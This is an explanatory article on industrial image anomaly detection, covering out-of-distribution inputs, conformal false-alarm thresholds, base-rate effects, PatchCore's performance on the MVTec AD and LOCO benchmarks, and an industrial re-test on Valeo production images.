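# What Industrial Anomaly Detection Teaches About AI Systems Recognising Out-of-Scope Inputs

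## What it means for an input to be out of scope

Industrial anomaly detection is the automatic search for products, images or sensor signals that differ from what a factory normally produces. It usually uses a program that learns from examples of good output and raises an alarm at anything too unlike them. Image classifiers, language models and software agents have a related problem. They eventually receive inputs they cannot handle, and they tend to answer anyway unless somebody has built in a way to decline.

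Suppose a camera photographs metal brackets on a conveyor belt, and inspection software gives each picture an anomaly score, which is higher the less the picture resembles the good brackets it has seen. A scratched bracket, a sound bracket that looks dim because a lamp is failing, and a bracket of a new design with an extra hole could easily get the same score, but each calls for a different response. Somebody should pull the scratched bracket off the line. The dim bracket is fine, and a technician should change the lamp. The new bracket may be fine too, but the software has no basis for judging it, so a person should inspect brackets of that design until engineers have gathered examples and retrained the detector.

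### Unusual, wrong, or not the system's business

The score does not distinguish between three questions: whether the input is unusual, whether the system is likely to be wrong about it, and whether the system should act at all. The pictures from Monday and Tuesday are both unusual, but the software is right about Monday's and probably wrong about Tuesday's, either because it rejects a good bracket or because the dim light hides a real scratch. The software can also be wrong about an ordinary-looking picture, as when a crack is too fine for the camera to resolve.

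Each question has its own terms. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training data, whether or not the system can still handle it. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was built on. A harmless shift, technically a covariate shift, leaves the right answer unchanged. As the lamp fails, for example, a good bracket is still good, though the software may misjudge it. An input is out of scope when the system can't handle it reliably or isn't meant to handle it.

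An unusual input is not always one that a model gets wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measures the difference on image classifiers. One classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 93.7% of the original test pictures right. Its accuracy drops to 80.4% when the brightness is turned up to a factor of 2, and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. The decline doesn't show where the pictures become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected the whole factor-2 set would discard about four correct answers for every mistake it stopped.

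They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every foreign picture and accepts every ordinary one, and counted how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught. When the foreign pictures came from unfamiliar classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the mistakes in most experiments. All of these missed mistakes were on ordinary pictures. The share depends on the mix of pictures, because the classifier gets every picture of an unfamiliar class wrong. In a real stream with few foreign pictures, the detector would miss a larger share of the mistakes.

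Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. This definition is simple and easy to compute on a test set with known answers, but it includes inputs the model gets right by luck. Reliability seems a better standard for a working system, because nobody knows the right answer when an image arrives.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain from making a prediction, draws a similar distinction. Novelty rejection excludes inputs too unlike the training data, and the survey lists broken sensors and drift among the causes. Ambiguity rejection excludes inputs for which the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because two classes overlap, and more training data may not help. A filter placed before the model that examines only the input can typically handle only novelty rejection,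 because detecting ambiguity requires information from the model itself.

Whether the system should act at all depends partly on facts that no image contains. Engineers write down an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system may run, such as a particular bracket, lamp and belt speed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of monitor for a vision system that finds the runway during landing. One checks the stated conditions, one looks for unusual inputs, and one looks for anomalous behaviour in the model. These closely match the three questions. Meeting the stated conditions is not enough, however. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes regions within the design domain that the model never learned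 properly because the data were thin or faulty or the learning was insufficient.

A system can respond to an out-of-scope input by abstaining, deferring or halting. To abstain is to give no answer. To defer is to pass the decision to someone else, as when new brackets go to a human inspector. To halt is to stop an activity already under way, as when a production line stops until a technician has changed a lamp. If the system only abstains, someone still has to deal with the bracket on the belt. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) compares two plant layouts. False alarms may matter more where rejected parts are thrown away and a second inspection checks the parts that pass. Misses may matter more where parts leave the plant directly after the check, since a missed bacterium in food, for example, can put a customer in hospital.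 The same anomaly score can therefore justify different actions in two plants. Language models that may decline to answer also need a rule for weighing false alarms against misses.

A factory detector assesses the product, but not whether it is competent to do so. It has only one kind of alarm, so on Tuesday and Wednesday it reports "defective bracket" when the accurate message would be "unfit picture" or "unknown part". AI researchers have used the same methods to monitor models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) fitted an Isolation Forest to the class probabilities that an image classifier produced for ordinary held-out pictures. The Isolation Forest is a standard outlier detector that scores a data point by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest. When a new picture yields an unusual set of probabilities, the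 monitor treats the picture as foreign. This method still measures oddness, but in the model's output, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that an atypical or unconfident response is not the same as a foreign input.

### One-class training and the AUROC

Plants rarely have enough defects to train a detector on. Cui, Liu and Lian (2022) note in *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images* that most pictures from a production line show good parts, while the few defects come in many kinds. The common solution is to train a one-class detector on normal examples only. It needs no catalogue of faults and can flag a fault that nobody has seen before.

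Detectors compute the score in several ways. Reconstruction methods train a neural network to compress pictures of good parts and redraw them. The network should redraw a scratch badly, so the difference between the picture and the copy serves as the score. Cui and colleagues point out that some networks generalise so well that they redraw the scratch too, so the method can miss it. Other methods, such as the widely used PatchCore, use a network already trained on everyday photographs to turn the picture into lists of numbers, then measure their distance from those of good examples.

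The system flags any input whose score is above a threshold. A false alarm is a normal input that the system flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. A miss is an input that the system should have flagged but did not. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and Cui and colleagues regard this tradeoff as the field's core unsolved problem.

To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. Suppose three good brackets score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two scratched ones score 0.3 and 0.9. Of the six pairs of one good and one scratched bracket, the scratched bracket scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 83%.

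AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it may not change when the lamp fails. If the lamp adds 0.5 to every bracket's score, good or bad, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold set at 0.45 the week before now flags every bracket on the belt.

Even without any shift, a detector with a high AUROC can miss many defects once its threshold is set. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) tested three detectors on factory images and set each threshold from 150 normal images, aiming for no more than 10% false alarms. The best combination of detector and imaging method reached an AUROC of 97.4% and caught 70.7% of the point defects, which are very small flaws. The AUROC covers every type of defect, so the two figures describe slightly different populations. Across three random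 divisions of the data, the AUROC varied by about 0.6 percentage points, while the share of point defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

### Setting a threshold from normal data alone

A plant with no defects on file can still choose a threshold that limits false alarms to a known rate. Suppose it keeps pictures of 99 good brackets out of training and scores them with the finished detector. It then flags a new bracket when at most 4 of those 99 scores equal or exceed the new bracket's score.

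*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) expresses this as a conformal p-value. If k of n held-out normal scores are at least as high as the new score, the p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1). Here n is 99 and k is 4, so the p-value is 5/100, or 5%. Flagging every input with a p-value of 5% or less caps the false alarm rate at 5%.

If the new bracket is good and comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The rule flags it only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 in 100 chance. Ties can only lower that chance. This proof assumes nothing about the detector except that it stays fixed after training. A detector that gives random scores would also meet the cap, but it would catch only about 5% of the defects.

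The cap also holds only on average over all the sets of 99 brackets that the plant might have drawn, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The plant has only one set, and by the binomial formula that Deng uses, about 44% of such sets would give an actual false alarm rate above 5%. A plant that wants more assurance can flag only brackets that score above the second-highest of the 99. This gives 96% confidence that the actual rate is 5% or lower, but leads to more misses.

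The number of normal pictures limits how low a false alarm rate anyone can claim. If the threshold is set at the highest of m normal scores, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds a target α is at most (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than the target, one needs 59 normal pictures for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

All of this depends on the old and new normal scores coming from the same source. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the order of the scores carries no information. The failing lamp breaks this condition, so the 5% figure no longer holds. Deng advises considering recalibration after any change to the camera, illumination, tooling, material or process.

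Production can also drift without anybody noticing. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, trained models to filter out false alarms from a machine that inspects solder joints on circuit boards. Unlike one-class detectors, these classifiers learned from labelled defects and false alarms, but their thresholds posed the same problem. In a conventional test, two models met the targets on average, letting through at most 1% of the real defects and sparing the inspectors at least 40% of the false alarms. On later data from the same production, with the thresholds unchanged, they let through between 5% and 15% of the defects.

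Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a way to partly correct for harmless shifts by giving more weight to the held-out pictures that resemble the new conditions. This works only where the old and new conditions overlap. If some of the 99 pictures are dim, they can stand in for pictures taken on a dim afternoon. But the old brackets all lack the extra hole, so no weighting can make them represent brackets that have it.

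They also describe a way to tell one odd part from a change in the whole stream. In one version, a running tally starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each new part, where p is the part's p-value. A scratched bracket with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the tally by 5, and the ordinary brackets that follow usually shrink it again. Six dim brackets in a row, each with a p-value of 0.05, would raise it from 1 to 125, past an alarm level of 100. If nothing has changed, the tally has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. That bound requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which a single fixed set of held-out scores does not strictly guarantee. A new bracket design would produce the same kind of run as a failing lamp, so somebody has to check the production schedule or the lamp to find the cause.

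### Why most alarms are false when defects are rare

A 5% false alarm rate means that a detector flags 5% of good parts, so most of its alarms can still be false when defects are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 brackets are defective, and a detector with this rate catches 95% of defects. It flags 95 of the 100 defective brackets and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are real.

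Most alarms are false because good brackets outnumber bad ones 99 to 1. Catching all 100 defects would raise the share of real alarms to only about 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to 49%, and reaching 90% would take a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, which requires 2,995 normal pictures by Deng's calculation. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

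Some procedures directly control the share of false alarms among all alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues include one of them, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, in their software. It sorts the p-values of a whole batch and requires much smaller ones when few parts stand out. With 99 held-out scores, no p-value can fall below 0.01. To keep the expected share of false alarms at 10% in a batch of 10,000 parts, the procedure would then need at least 1,000 parts at that minimum before it flagged any. Reducing false alarms this way therefore also requires more normal examples.

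Real defect rates can be lower than the assumed 1%. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors* lists a Bosch production-line dataset of 1,183,747 items with a defect rate of 0.6%. At that rate, about one in ten of the same detector's alarms would be real. In Pfab and Rothering's solder-joint data, roughly 99% of the items flagged by the inspection machine were false alarms. A program that classified all the flagged items as good would have been 99.2% accurate on their test data but would have caught no defects.

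People have to check those alarms. Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield*, a customer story that promotes the company's own product, gives figures for its factory in Rastatt, Germany, from before the new software was installed. The optical inspection machines flagged 40% of circuit boards, and 97.5% of those alarms were false, or 39 false alarms and one real one for every 100 boards. Tobias Morlock, who heads process and technology there, called the result "alarm fatigue", in which operators who check so many good boards become more likely to approve a bad one.

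## PatchCore on the MVTec AD benchmark

Researchers usually test detectors for factory images on MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 photographs from the machine-vision software company MVTec (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019). PatchCore, which uses a pretrained network to compare new pictures with pictures of good products, almost always gives defective products in this collection higher anomaly scores than good ones. It does much worse on a second MVTec collection, in which a product can be defective even though no part of it looks damaged.

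### What the benchmark contains

MVTec AD has 15 categories. Five are textures (carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood) and ten are objects, including bottles, pills, screws, transistors and zippers. The 3,629 training images show only good examples. Of the 1,725 test images, 467 show good examples and 1,258 show defective ones, covering 73 types of defect such as scratches, dents, contamination and missing parts. Bergmann and colleagues made the defects by hand to resemble those that occur in real production. They also outlined each defect so that others could check whether a detector had located it correctly.

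Each category is a separate task. A researcher builds one detector from 267 pictures of good pills and tests it only on pills, then builds another from 320 pictures of good screws. The training sets range from 60 pictures of toothbrushes to 391 of hazelnuts. All the pictures come from the same kind of industrial camera under tightly controlled lighting, although the team varied the light for some objects. Pills and toothbrushes lie in roughly the same position in every picture, while screws and hazelnuts lie at random angles.

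The methods of 2019 did poorly on these pictures. Bergmann and colleagues set most thresholds using only good pictures. They raised each threshold until the largest suspicious region on held-out good pictures fell just below a chosen size. With its threshold set this way, one reconstruction network passed 95% of the good screws but caught only 6% of the defective ones. On hazelnuts, the same kind of network had a pixel-level AUROC of 97%, but the regions it marked barely overlapped the real defects.

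### How PatchCore scores a picture

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) presented PatchCore in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. It uses a network already trained on everyday photographs and keeps the weights fixed, so it involves no training on the product.

A picture passes through four blocks of the network. The early blocks respond to simple things such as edges and colours, and the last responds to whole objects such as dogs and cars. PatchCore uses the outputs of the second and third blocks. By the last block, the network has lost much of the detail about where things are, and its features suit the classes of everyday photographs better than industrial defects such as scratches on screws.

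For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the second block produces a grid of 28 by 28 positions, or 784. Each position has a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch of the picture around it. PatchCore averages each vector with those of its eight neighbours, so that each one covers a slightly larger area and small shifts of the product matter less. Roth and colleagues tried several neighbourhood sizes, and three by three worked best. PatchCore then stretches the third block's coarser grid to the same size and combines the two.

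The vectors from all the good training pictures form the memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) puts a typical category of 200 to 300 pictures at about 200,000 vectors, which is too many to search quickly. PatchCore therefore keeps only a coreset, a small subset chosen to cover the whole bank. The ideal coreset of a given size minimises the largest distance from any original vector to its nearest kept one. Finding it is impractical for large banks, so the program starts with one vector and repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from its nearest kept vector. Keeping 1% of the vectors reduced the time per picture from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and lowered the AUROC only from 99.1% to 99.0%.

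When a new picture arrives, PatchCore computes its 784 vectors and finds the distance from each one to the nearest vector in the bank. The largest of these distances is the basis of the picture's anomaly score:

s* = max over patches p of ( min over stored vectors m of ‖p − m‖ )

PatchCore scores the whole picture by its worst patch, because one damaged patch is enough to make a product defective. To make a heat map, the program arranges the 784 distances in a grid according to the positions of their patches, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and smooths it.

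### A worked example with two numbers per patch

Suppose the network described each patch of a bracket with two numbers instead of hundreds. The good brackets give six vectors: (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) from bare metal, (8,1) and (8,2) from an edge, and (4,5) from a drilled hole. PatchCore has to keep three of them.

The selection starts with (1,1), then adds the farthest vector, (8,2), at a distance of 7.1. The vector (4,5) is 5 away from both, while every other vector is within 1 of a kept one, so (4,5) completes the coreset. Three vectors picked at random would leave out the hole's vector half the time, and the detector would then flag good brackets for having a hole in them.

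A new bracket has a scratch. Four of its patches give these distances:

| Patch | To metal (1,1) | To edge (8,2) | To hole (4,5) | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal (2,1) | 1.0 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Edge (8,2) | 7.1 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Hole (4,4) | 4.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Scratch (1,5) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The bracket scores 3, and without the scratch it would have scored 1, so a threshold of 2 separates the two cases. Averaging the patch distances would work much less well in a real picture. If 783 patches had a distance of 1 and the scratched one had a distance of 3, the average would be 1.003.

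The full method also multiplies the score by a factor that depends on how isolated the nearest stored vector is. For a patch p whose nearest stored vector is m*, the factor is 1 − exp‖p − m*‖ / Σ exp‖p − m‖, where the sum runs over a few stored vectors close to m*. With all three kept vectors in the sum, the factor for the scratch is 0.99 and the score hardly changes. If the three were in a tight cluster, each about 3 away from the scratch, the factor would be about two-thirds and the score about 2. A patch closest to a rare kind of normal patch therefore gets a higher score than one at the same distance from a common kind.

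PatchCore also treats all the numbers in a vector as equally important and unrelated, as Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma (2026) point out in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*. If the vectors for good metal varied widely in the first number and hardly at all in the second, a change of 1 in the second should count for more. Their version rescales the vectors accordingly and builds the bank in small batches. On MVTec AD, it cut peak memory from 5.41 to 2.78 gigabytes with little loss in ranking.

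### Other definitions of normal

PatchCore treats an image patch as normal if it closely resembles a patch from a defect-free image. Other types of detector also learn mostly or entirely from defect-free images, but they define normal differently.

A student–teacher detector has two networks. The teacher is trained on everyday photographs and then frozen, and the student learns to reproduce its outputs on pictures of defect-free products. The student hasn't been trained on scratches, so its output for a scratch differs from the teacher's, and the size of the difference is the anomaly score. The detector therefore treats as normal whatever the student has learned to imitate. These detectors can be very fast because they have no memory bank to search. *EfficientAD* (2024) describes one that processes more than 600 pictures a second.

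Normalizing flows estimate how probable a picture's features are. A flow is a reversible network that learns to turn the feature vectors of good pictures into points that follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. Because the network is reversible, the program can calculate a new vector's exact probability density under the model. It takes the density of the transformed point and corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space there. A low density gives a high anomaly score, so a vector counts as normal if it is common among good pictures. PatchCore's basic distance, by contrast, ignores how common a vector is. In the example, only one of the six vectors came from the drilled hole, so a flow would tend to give the hole a higher anomaly score than bare metal.

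Reconstruction methods treat whatever a network can redraw as normal. The network redraws some defects too well, and it can also spoil normal details. In the 2019 tests, one network could not reproduce the coloured speckles on pills and marked them as anomalies. Newer methods often reconstruct the features of a pretrained network instead of the pixels. *LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026) does this, but it still needs an added mechanism to stop its network from copying anomalies into the reconstruction.

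Methods in the fourth family create artificial defects by pasting random textures or cut-out pieces onto pictures of defect-free products, then train a network to find the altered regions. DRAEM, a well-known example, first restores the picture and then compares the restored version with the damaged one. The network learns a boundary between undamaged and artificially damaged regions, and anything on the undamaged side counts as normal. The method depends on real defects resembling the artificial ones closely enough for the network to detect them, which is easier to arrange for a scratch than for a wrongly assembled product.

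### Why the benchmark was nearly solved

In a comparison by Roth and colleagues, PatchCore averaged an AUROC of 99.1% across the 15 MVTec AD categories, compared with 97.9% for the best earlier method. It scored 100% on six categories, and its lowest score was 96.6%, on pills. Combining three networks and using larger images raised the average to 99.6%. The review *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) lists a student–teacher detector at 99.8%.

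Roth and colleagues also found that PatchCore misjudged 42 of the 1,725 test pictures, flagging 19 of good parts and passing 23 of defective ones. The false alarm rate was about 4% and the miss rate about 2%. On a line where 1% of parts are defective, only about one alarm in five would be real at these rates. The count is also optimistic because the thresholds were chosen to maximise the F1 score, which balances the share of alarms that are real against the share of defects caught. Calculating that score requires the correct labels for the test pictures, which a plant doesn't have.

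Several of the 42 mistakes were false alarms on good products with a visible irregularity that somebody could reasonably have labelled a defect. Another was a miss that happened because the program had cropped the defect out of the picture. Because so few errors remain and some depend on debatable labels, a gain from 99.6% to 99.8% is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

The benchmark is easy for this kind of method. The steady camera and lighting keep good pictures alike, so a new good patch nearly always has a close match in the bank. The defects are visible, and most change the look of a small area, which is what a worst-patch score measures. Newer collections such as MVTec AD 2 have harder imaging conditions.

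Each detector also handles only one product, which is known in advance. The pill detector's bank, for example, is built only from pictures of pills. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Library for Benchmarking Multi-class Visual Anomaly Detection*, tested a harder setup in which one model covers every category. PatchCore then needed more than nine hours to process the MVTec AD test pictures, and it ran out of memory on two larger datasets. This is a limit of computing rather than accuracy, but it shows how much the method depends on a small bank for a known product.

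The borrowed network probably matters most. It already describes edges, textures and colours well, so a few pictures of the product are enough to show which of them are normal. PatchCore reached 84.1% with one picture of a defect-free product per category, 91.0% with five and 97.7% with fifty. But borrowed features were not enough by themselves. SPADE, an earlier detector, also used a pretrained network, but it scored each picture by a single description of the whole, taken from the network's last layer, and reached only 85.5%. PatchCore's gain came largely from using features from the network's middle layers and examining each patch separately. The main limitation, according to the PatchCore paper, is that the method depends on how well features learned from everyday photographs suit the product.

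### Defects in which every patch looks normal

Suppose a worker forgets to drill the hole in a bracket. The picture shows bare metal where the hole should be, and the bank already contains vectors for bare metal. In the two-number example, every patch lies within 1 of a stored vector, so the bracket scores no higher than a good one. The bank doesn't record where each patch came from or how many of each kind a bracket should have.

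An undrilled hole is a logical defect because the product breaks a rule about which parts it should have, how many, or where. Scratches and dents are structural defects, which change how a small area looks. *EviRef* (2026) observes that conventional detectors rely on the assumption that an anomaly alters a local region, and that this assumption fails for logical defects.

A real network misses fewer defects than the one in the example because its patches overlap and each covers a fairly wide area, so a part in the wrong place can produce an unfamiliar patch at its border. *UniSLAD* (2026) notes that MVTec AD contains some logical defects among the cables, capsules and transistors. PatchCore scores 100% on transistors, so each logical defect there must have changed at least one patch noticeably.

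MVTec built a second collection, MVTec LOCO AD, to test logical anomalies properly. Its 3,644 images show breakfast boxes, juice bottles, pushpins, bags of screws and splicing connectors, which join cables. MVTec's examples of a logical anomaly are a permitted object in an invalid place and a missing required object. Counting parts does not catch every logical anomaly. *SGDB* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows two bags of screws with the same number of each part, but one bag is wrong because it contains a part of the wrong length.

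Zhang, Xu and Zhou ran old and new detectors on both MVTec collections in *LogiCo*. CSAD, SALAD and LogiCo are designed for logical defects, while PatchCore and Dinomaly are general detectors. The figures are AUROC in per cent. The LOCO average weights the two kinds of defect equally.

| Detector | LOCO, logical | LOCO, structural | LOCO, average | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | not given | not given | 75.6 | 99.1 |
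| Dinomaly | 73.7 | 93.0 | 83.4 | 99.6 |
| CSAD | 92.6 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 95.8 |
| SALAD | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| LogiCo | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 99.6 |

Dinomaly's near-perfect score on MVTec AD did not predict its 73.7% on logical defects. Older families of methods do no better. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists DRAEM at 72.8% on logical defects. DRAEM's training is based entirely on artificial damage, but only damage to surfaces.

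The specialised detectors first divide a picture into its components. LogiCo uses a network that matches patches to words such as "peach" and "orange", which someone has to supply for each product. It then replaces each patch's vector with the average vector for its component, which removes scratches and texture but keeps the layout. During training, LogiCo deletes, adds, swaps and partly erases components, and a network learns to restore the normal arrangement. A second network looks for surface damage, and a third checks the map of components for wrong quantities. LogiCo puts the three scores on a common scale and uses the highest.

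The method needs more than one part because, when the parts were tested separately, no single definition of normal covered both kinds of defect well. The surface network scored 94.9% on structural defects but 75.3% on logical ones. The network that restores the arrangement scored 84.6% on structural defects and 90.9% on logical ones.

Counting remains difficult when parts are small and alike. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes a detector that scores 99.4% on logical defects in breakfast boxes but 77.2% in bags of screws. GCAD, the first detector designed for the collection, scored 56.0% on the screws, barely above chance. PSAD reached 99.3%, but people had to label the parts in some of its training pictures.

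Ji and colleagues report the highest recent figure for logical defects alone, 98.2%. Their program identifies each component, measures it, and compares the results with requirements such as "two bolts". For a bag with an overlong screw, it reported a length of 428 pixels, above the limit of 363. With the threshold set from separate good pictures, it flagged 1.4% of the good test pictures as defective. However, the team had looked at the public test pictures while developing the method, so it might score lower on new pictures.

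Small differences between these detectors also deserve little weight, because the same detector can score differently when different researchers run it. In *SALAD*, Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2025) reported that their detector averaged 96.1% on LOCO, but Zhang, Xu and Zhou got 93.2% when they ran it. On logical defects alone, it scored 91.7% when Zhang and colleagues ran it and 96.4% when Ji and colleagues did.

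Ji and colleagues' program gets its high score partly from information that one-class detectors don't use. People labelled the components in its training images and wrote down each product's requirements. Limits on length and position came from good examples, but a person had to supply rules such as the number of bolts. On another dataset, the program found the required number of each cookie and dish in an image labelled anomalous, gave the image a score of zero and passed it.

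## The Valeo and Intel re-test on factory images

A near-perfect score on MVTec AD is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on another product. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) at the car-parts maker Valeo and the chipmaker Intel tested eleven detectors on nine other image collections under the same rules. On images from a Valeo production line, PatchCore clearly beat two newer detectors that had outscored it on MVTec AD.

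### The rules and the pictures

Baitieva and colleagues object to two common practices. Some researchers check their detector against the test pictures throughout training and publish the score from the best epoch (one pass through the training pictures). Others crop every picture to its centre, which removes false alarms near the edges but hides any defect there. In the re-test, Baitieva's team trained each detector for a fixed number of epochs and scored only the final version. Every detector received the whole picture at 256 by 256 pixels, and nearly all used the same pretrained network.

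The main comparison covers eight one-class detectors on eight collections. The ninth collection appears only in an experiment on changed lighting, viewpoint and background. The two newer detectors are SimpleNet, which learns to tell the features of good pictures from the same features with random noise added, and GLASS, which directs the noise more carefully and also pastes textures onto the pictures.

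The production-line collection is VAD, the Valeo Anomaly Dataset. *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* (Baitieva, Hurych and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 5,000 pictures of one type of part, a round piezoelectric element with two wires that run from solder dots to pins. The training set has 2,000 good parts and 1,000 defective ones, though a one-class detector uses only the good ones. The test set has 1,000 of each. There are more than 20 types of defect, including cracks, burns and dirt, as well as logical defects such as a missing wire or a wire bent too far. Good parts also vary, with small scratches on the element and wires slightly off the centre of their solder dots counted as acceptable.

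*A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reported AUROCs on MVTec AD of 99.9% for its own detector GLASS, 99.5% for SimpleNet and 99.1% for PatchCore. In the re-test on VAD, PatchCore scored 88.0%, GLASS 79.2% and SimpleNet 69.7%.

### How many good parts pass without a person

AUROC weights all errors equally, but letting a defective part reach a customer costs far more than rechecking a good one. The re-test therefore also reports PG2, short for "presorted good at 2%", which is the share of good parts that pass when the anomaly-score threshold is set so that 2% of defective parts also pass.

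PatchCore's PG2 on VAD is 16.5%, so in a batch of 9,900 good parts and 100 defective ones, about 1,630 good parts and 2 defective ones would pass automatically. Inspectors would check the other 8,270 or so good parts and 98 defective ones. The detector would reduce their work by about 16%, and only one in 85 of the parts they check would be defective.

| Detector | AUROC on VAD (%) | PG2 on VAD (%) | Good parts passed, of 9,900 |
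|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.0 | 16.5 | 1,630 |
| MMR | 87.6 | 27.6 | 2,730 |
| RD4AD | 84.7 | 20.1 | 1,990 |
| MSFlow | 84.4 | 26.6 | 2,630 |
| CSFlow | 82.2 | 17.1 | 1,690 |
| GLASS | 79.2 | 10.3 | 1,020 |
| SimpleNet | 69.7 | 5.3 | 520 |
| DRAEM | 57.7 | 1.8 | 180 |

Random scores would give a PG2 of 2%, so DRAEM does no better than chance on this measure. PatchCore has the highest AUROC but only the fifth-highest PG2. MMR, a reconstruction method, has a slightly lower AUROC than PatchCore but would pass about 1,100 more good parts.

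The two measures differ because PG2 depends on the defects that are hardest to see. Suppose 95% of defects score higher than every good part, and the scores of the other 5% are spread evenly among those of the good parts. The AUROC is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5%. The threshold may let through 2% of all defects, which is two-fifths of the hard-to-see ones, so two-fifths of the good parts fall below it. PG2 is therefore 40%, and a person has to check the other 60% of the good parts.

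Baitieva, Hurych and colleagues had already found a similar gap on VAD. EfficientAD, which the re-test left out because it is patented, had an AUROC of 89.1%, and PatchCore had 88.3%. With each threshold set to catch 95% of the defects, EfficientAD flagged 44.5% of the good parts and PatchCore flagged 60.4%.

PG2 is still an optimistic figure, because finding the right threshold requires defective parts with known labels. On VAD, the 20 lowest-scoring of the 1,000 defective test parts determine the threshold. A plant that sets its own threshold can use the same formula as for false alarms. To be 95% confident that no more than 2% of defects will pass, the plant needs 149 defective parts that were not used to choose the threshold, and the detector must flag all of them.

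### Mislabelled parts, known defects and larger pictures

One-class training assumes that the training set contains no defective parts, but inspectors can overlook up to 25% of some types of defect. To imitate such mistakes, Baitieva and colleagues replaced 4%, 8% or 16% of the good training images with defective ones. With 16% contamination, PatchCore's average AUROC across VAD and two other datasets fell from 89.2% to 84.7%, and SimpleNet's fell from 80.4% to 68.8%.

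A training picture of a defective part adds damaged patches to PatchCore's memory bank, so later parts with similar damage closely match the stored patches. Other kinds of damage still stand out, which may be why the decline is gradual. PatchCore's PG2 fell further, from 37.0% to 26.8%. InReaCh, a detector designed for unsorted training pictures, reached an AUROC of only 78.5% at the same level of contamination.

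Baitieva and colleagues also measured the share of defective parts a detector rejects when its threshold flags 2% of the good ones. For PatchCore, this share rose from 56.9% to 87.1% when 4% of the training pictures showed defective parts, a result that has no good explanation yet. The added defects came from the test set, so the test may have become easier, but they say only that the effect needs further investigation.

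Training on known defects helped little in these tests. DRA and DevNet, two detectors designed to learn from good and defective parts, received all 1,000 defective training pictures in VAD. They reached AUROCs of 88.6% and 89.0%, barely above the 88.0% for PatchCore, which was trained without any defects. On a collection of pills, with 50 known defects, both did worse than PatchCore.

An ordinary image classifier made better use of the same 1,000 defects, reaching an AUROC of 95.0% on VAD in the earlier tests by Baitieva, Hurych and colleagues. With only 100 defects to learn from, it reached 78.7%. It also tended to give low scores to types of defect missing from the training set, such as a burned wire or an extra wire. Only 165 of VAD's 1,000 defective test parts have such defects, so a good overall score can hide the problem. Combining the classifier with four one-class detectors raised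 the AUROC to 96.5%. When it was combined with PatchCore alone in a similar way, unfamiliar defects scored about as high as familiar ones. A plant that has collected many defects can therefore still benefit from a one-class detector.

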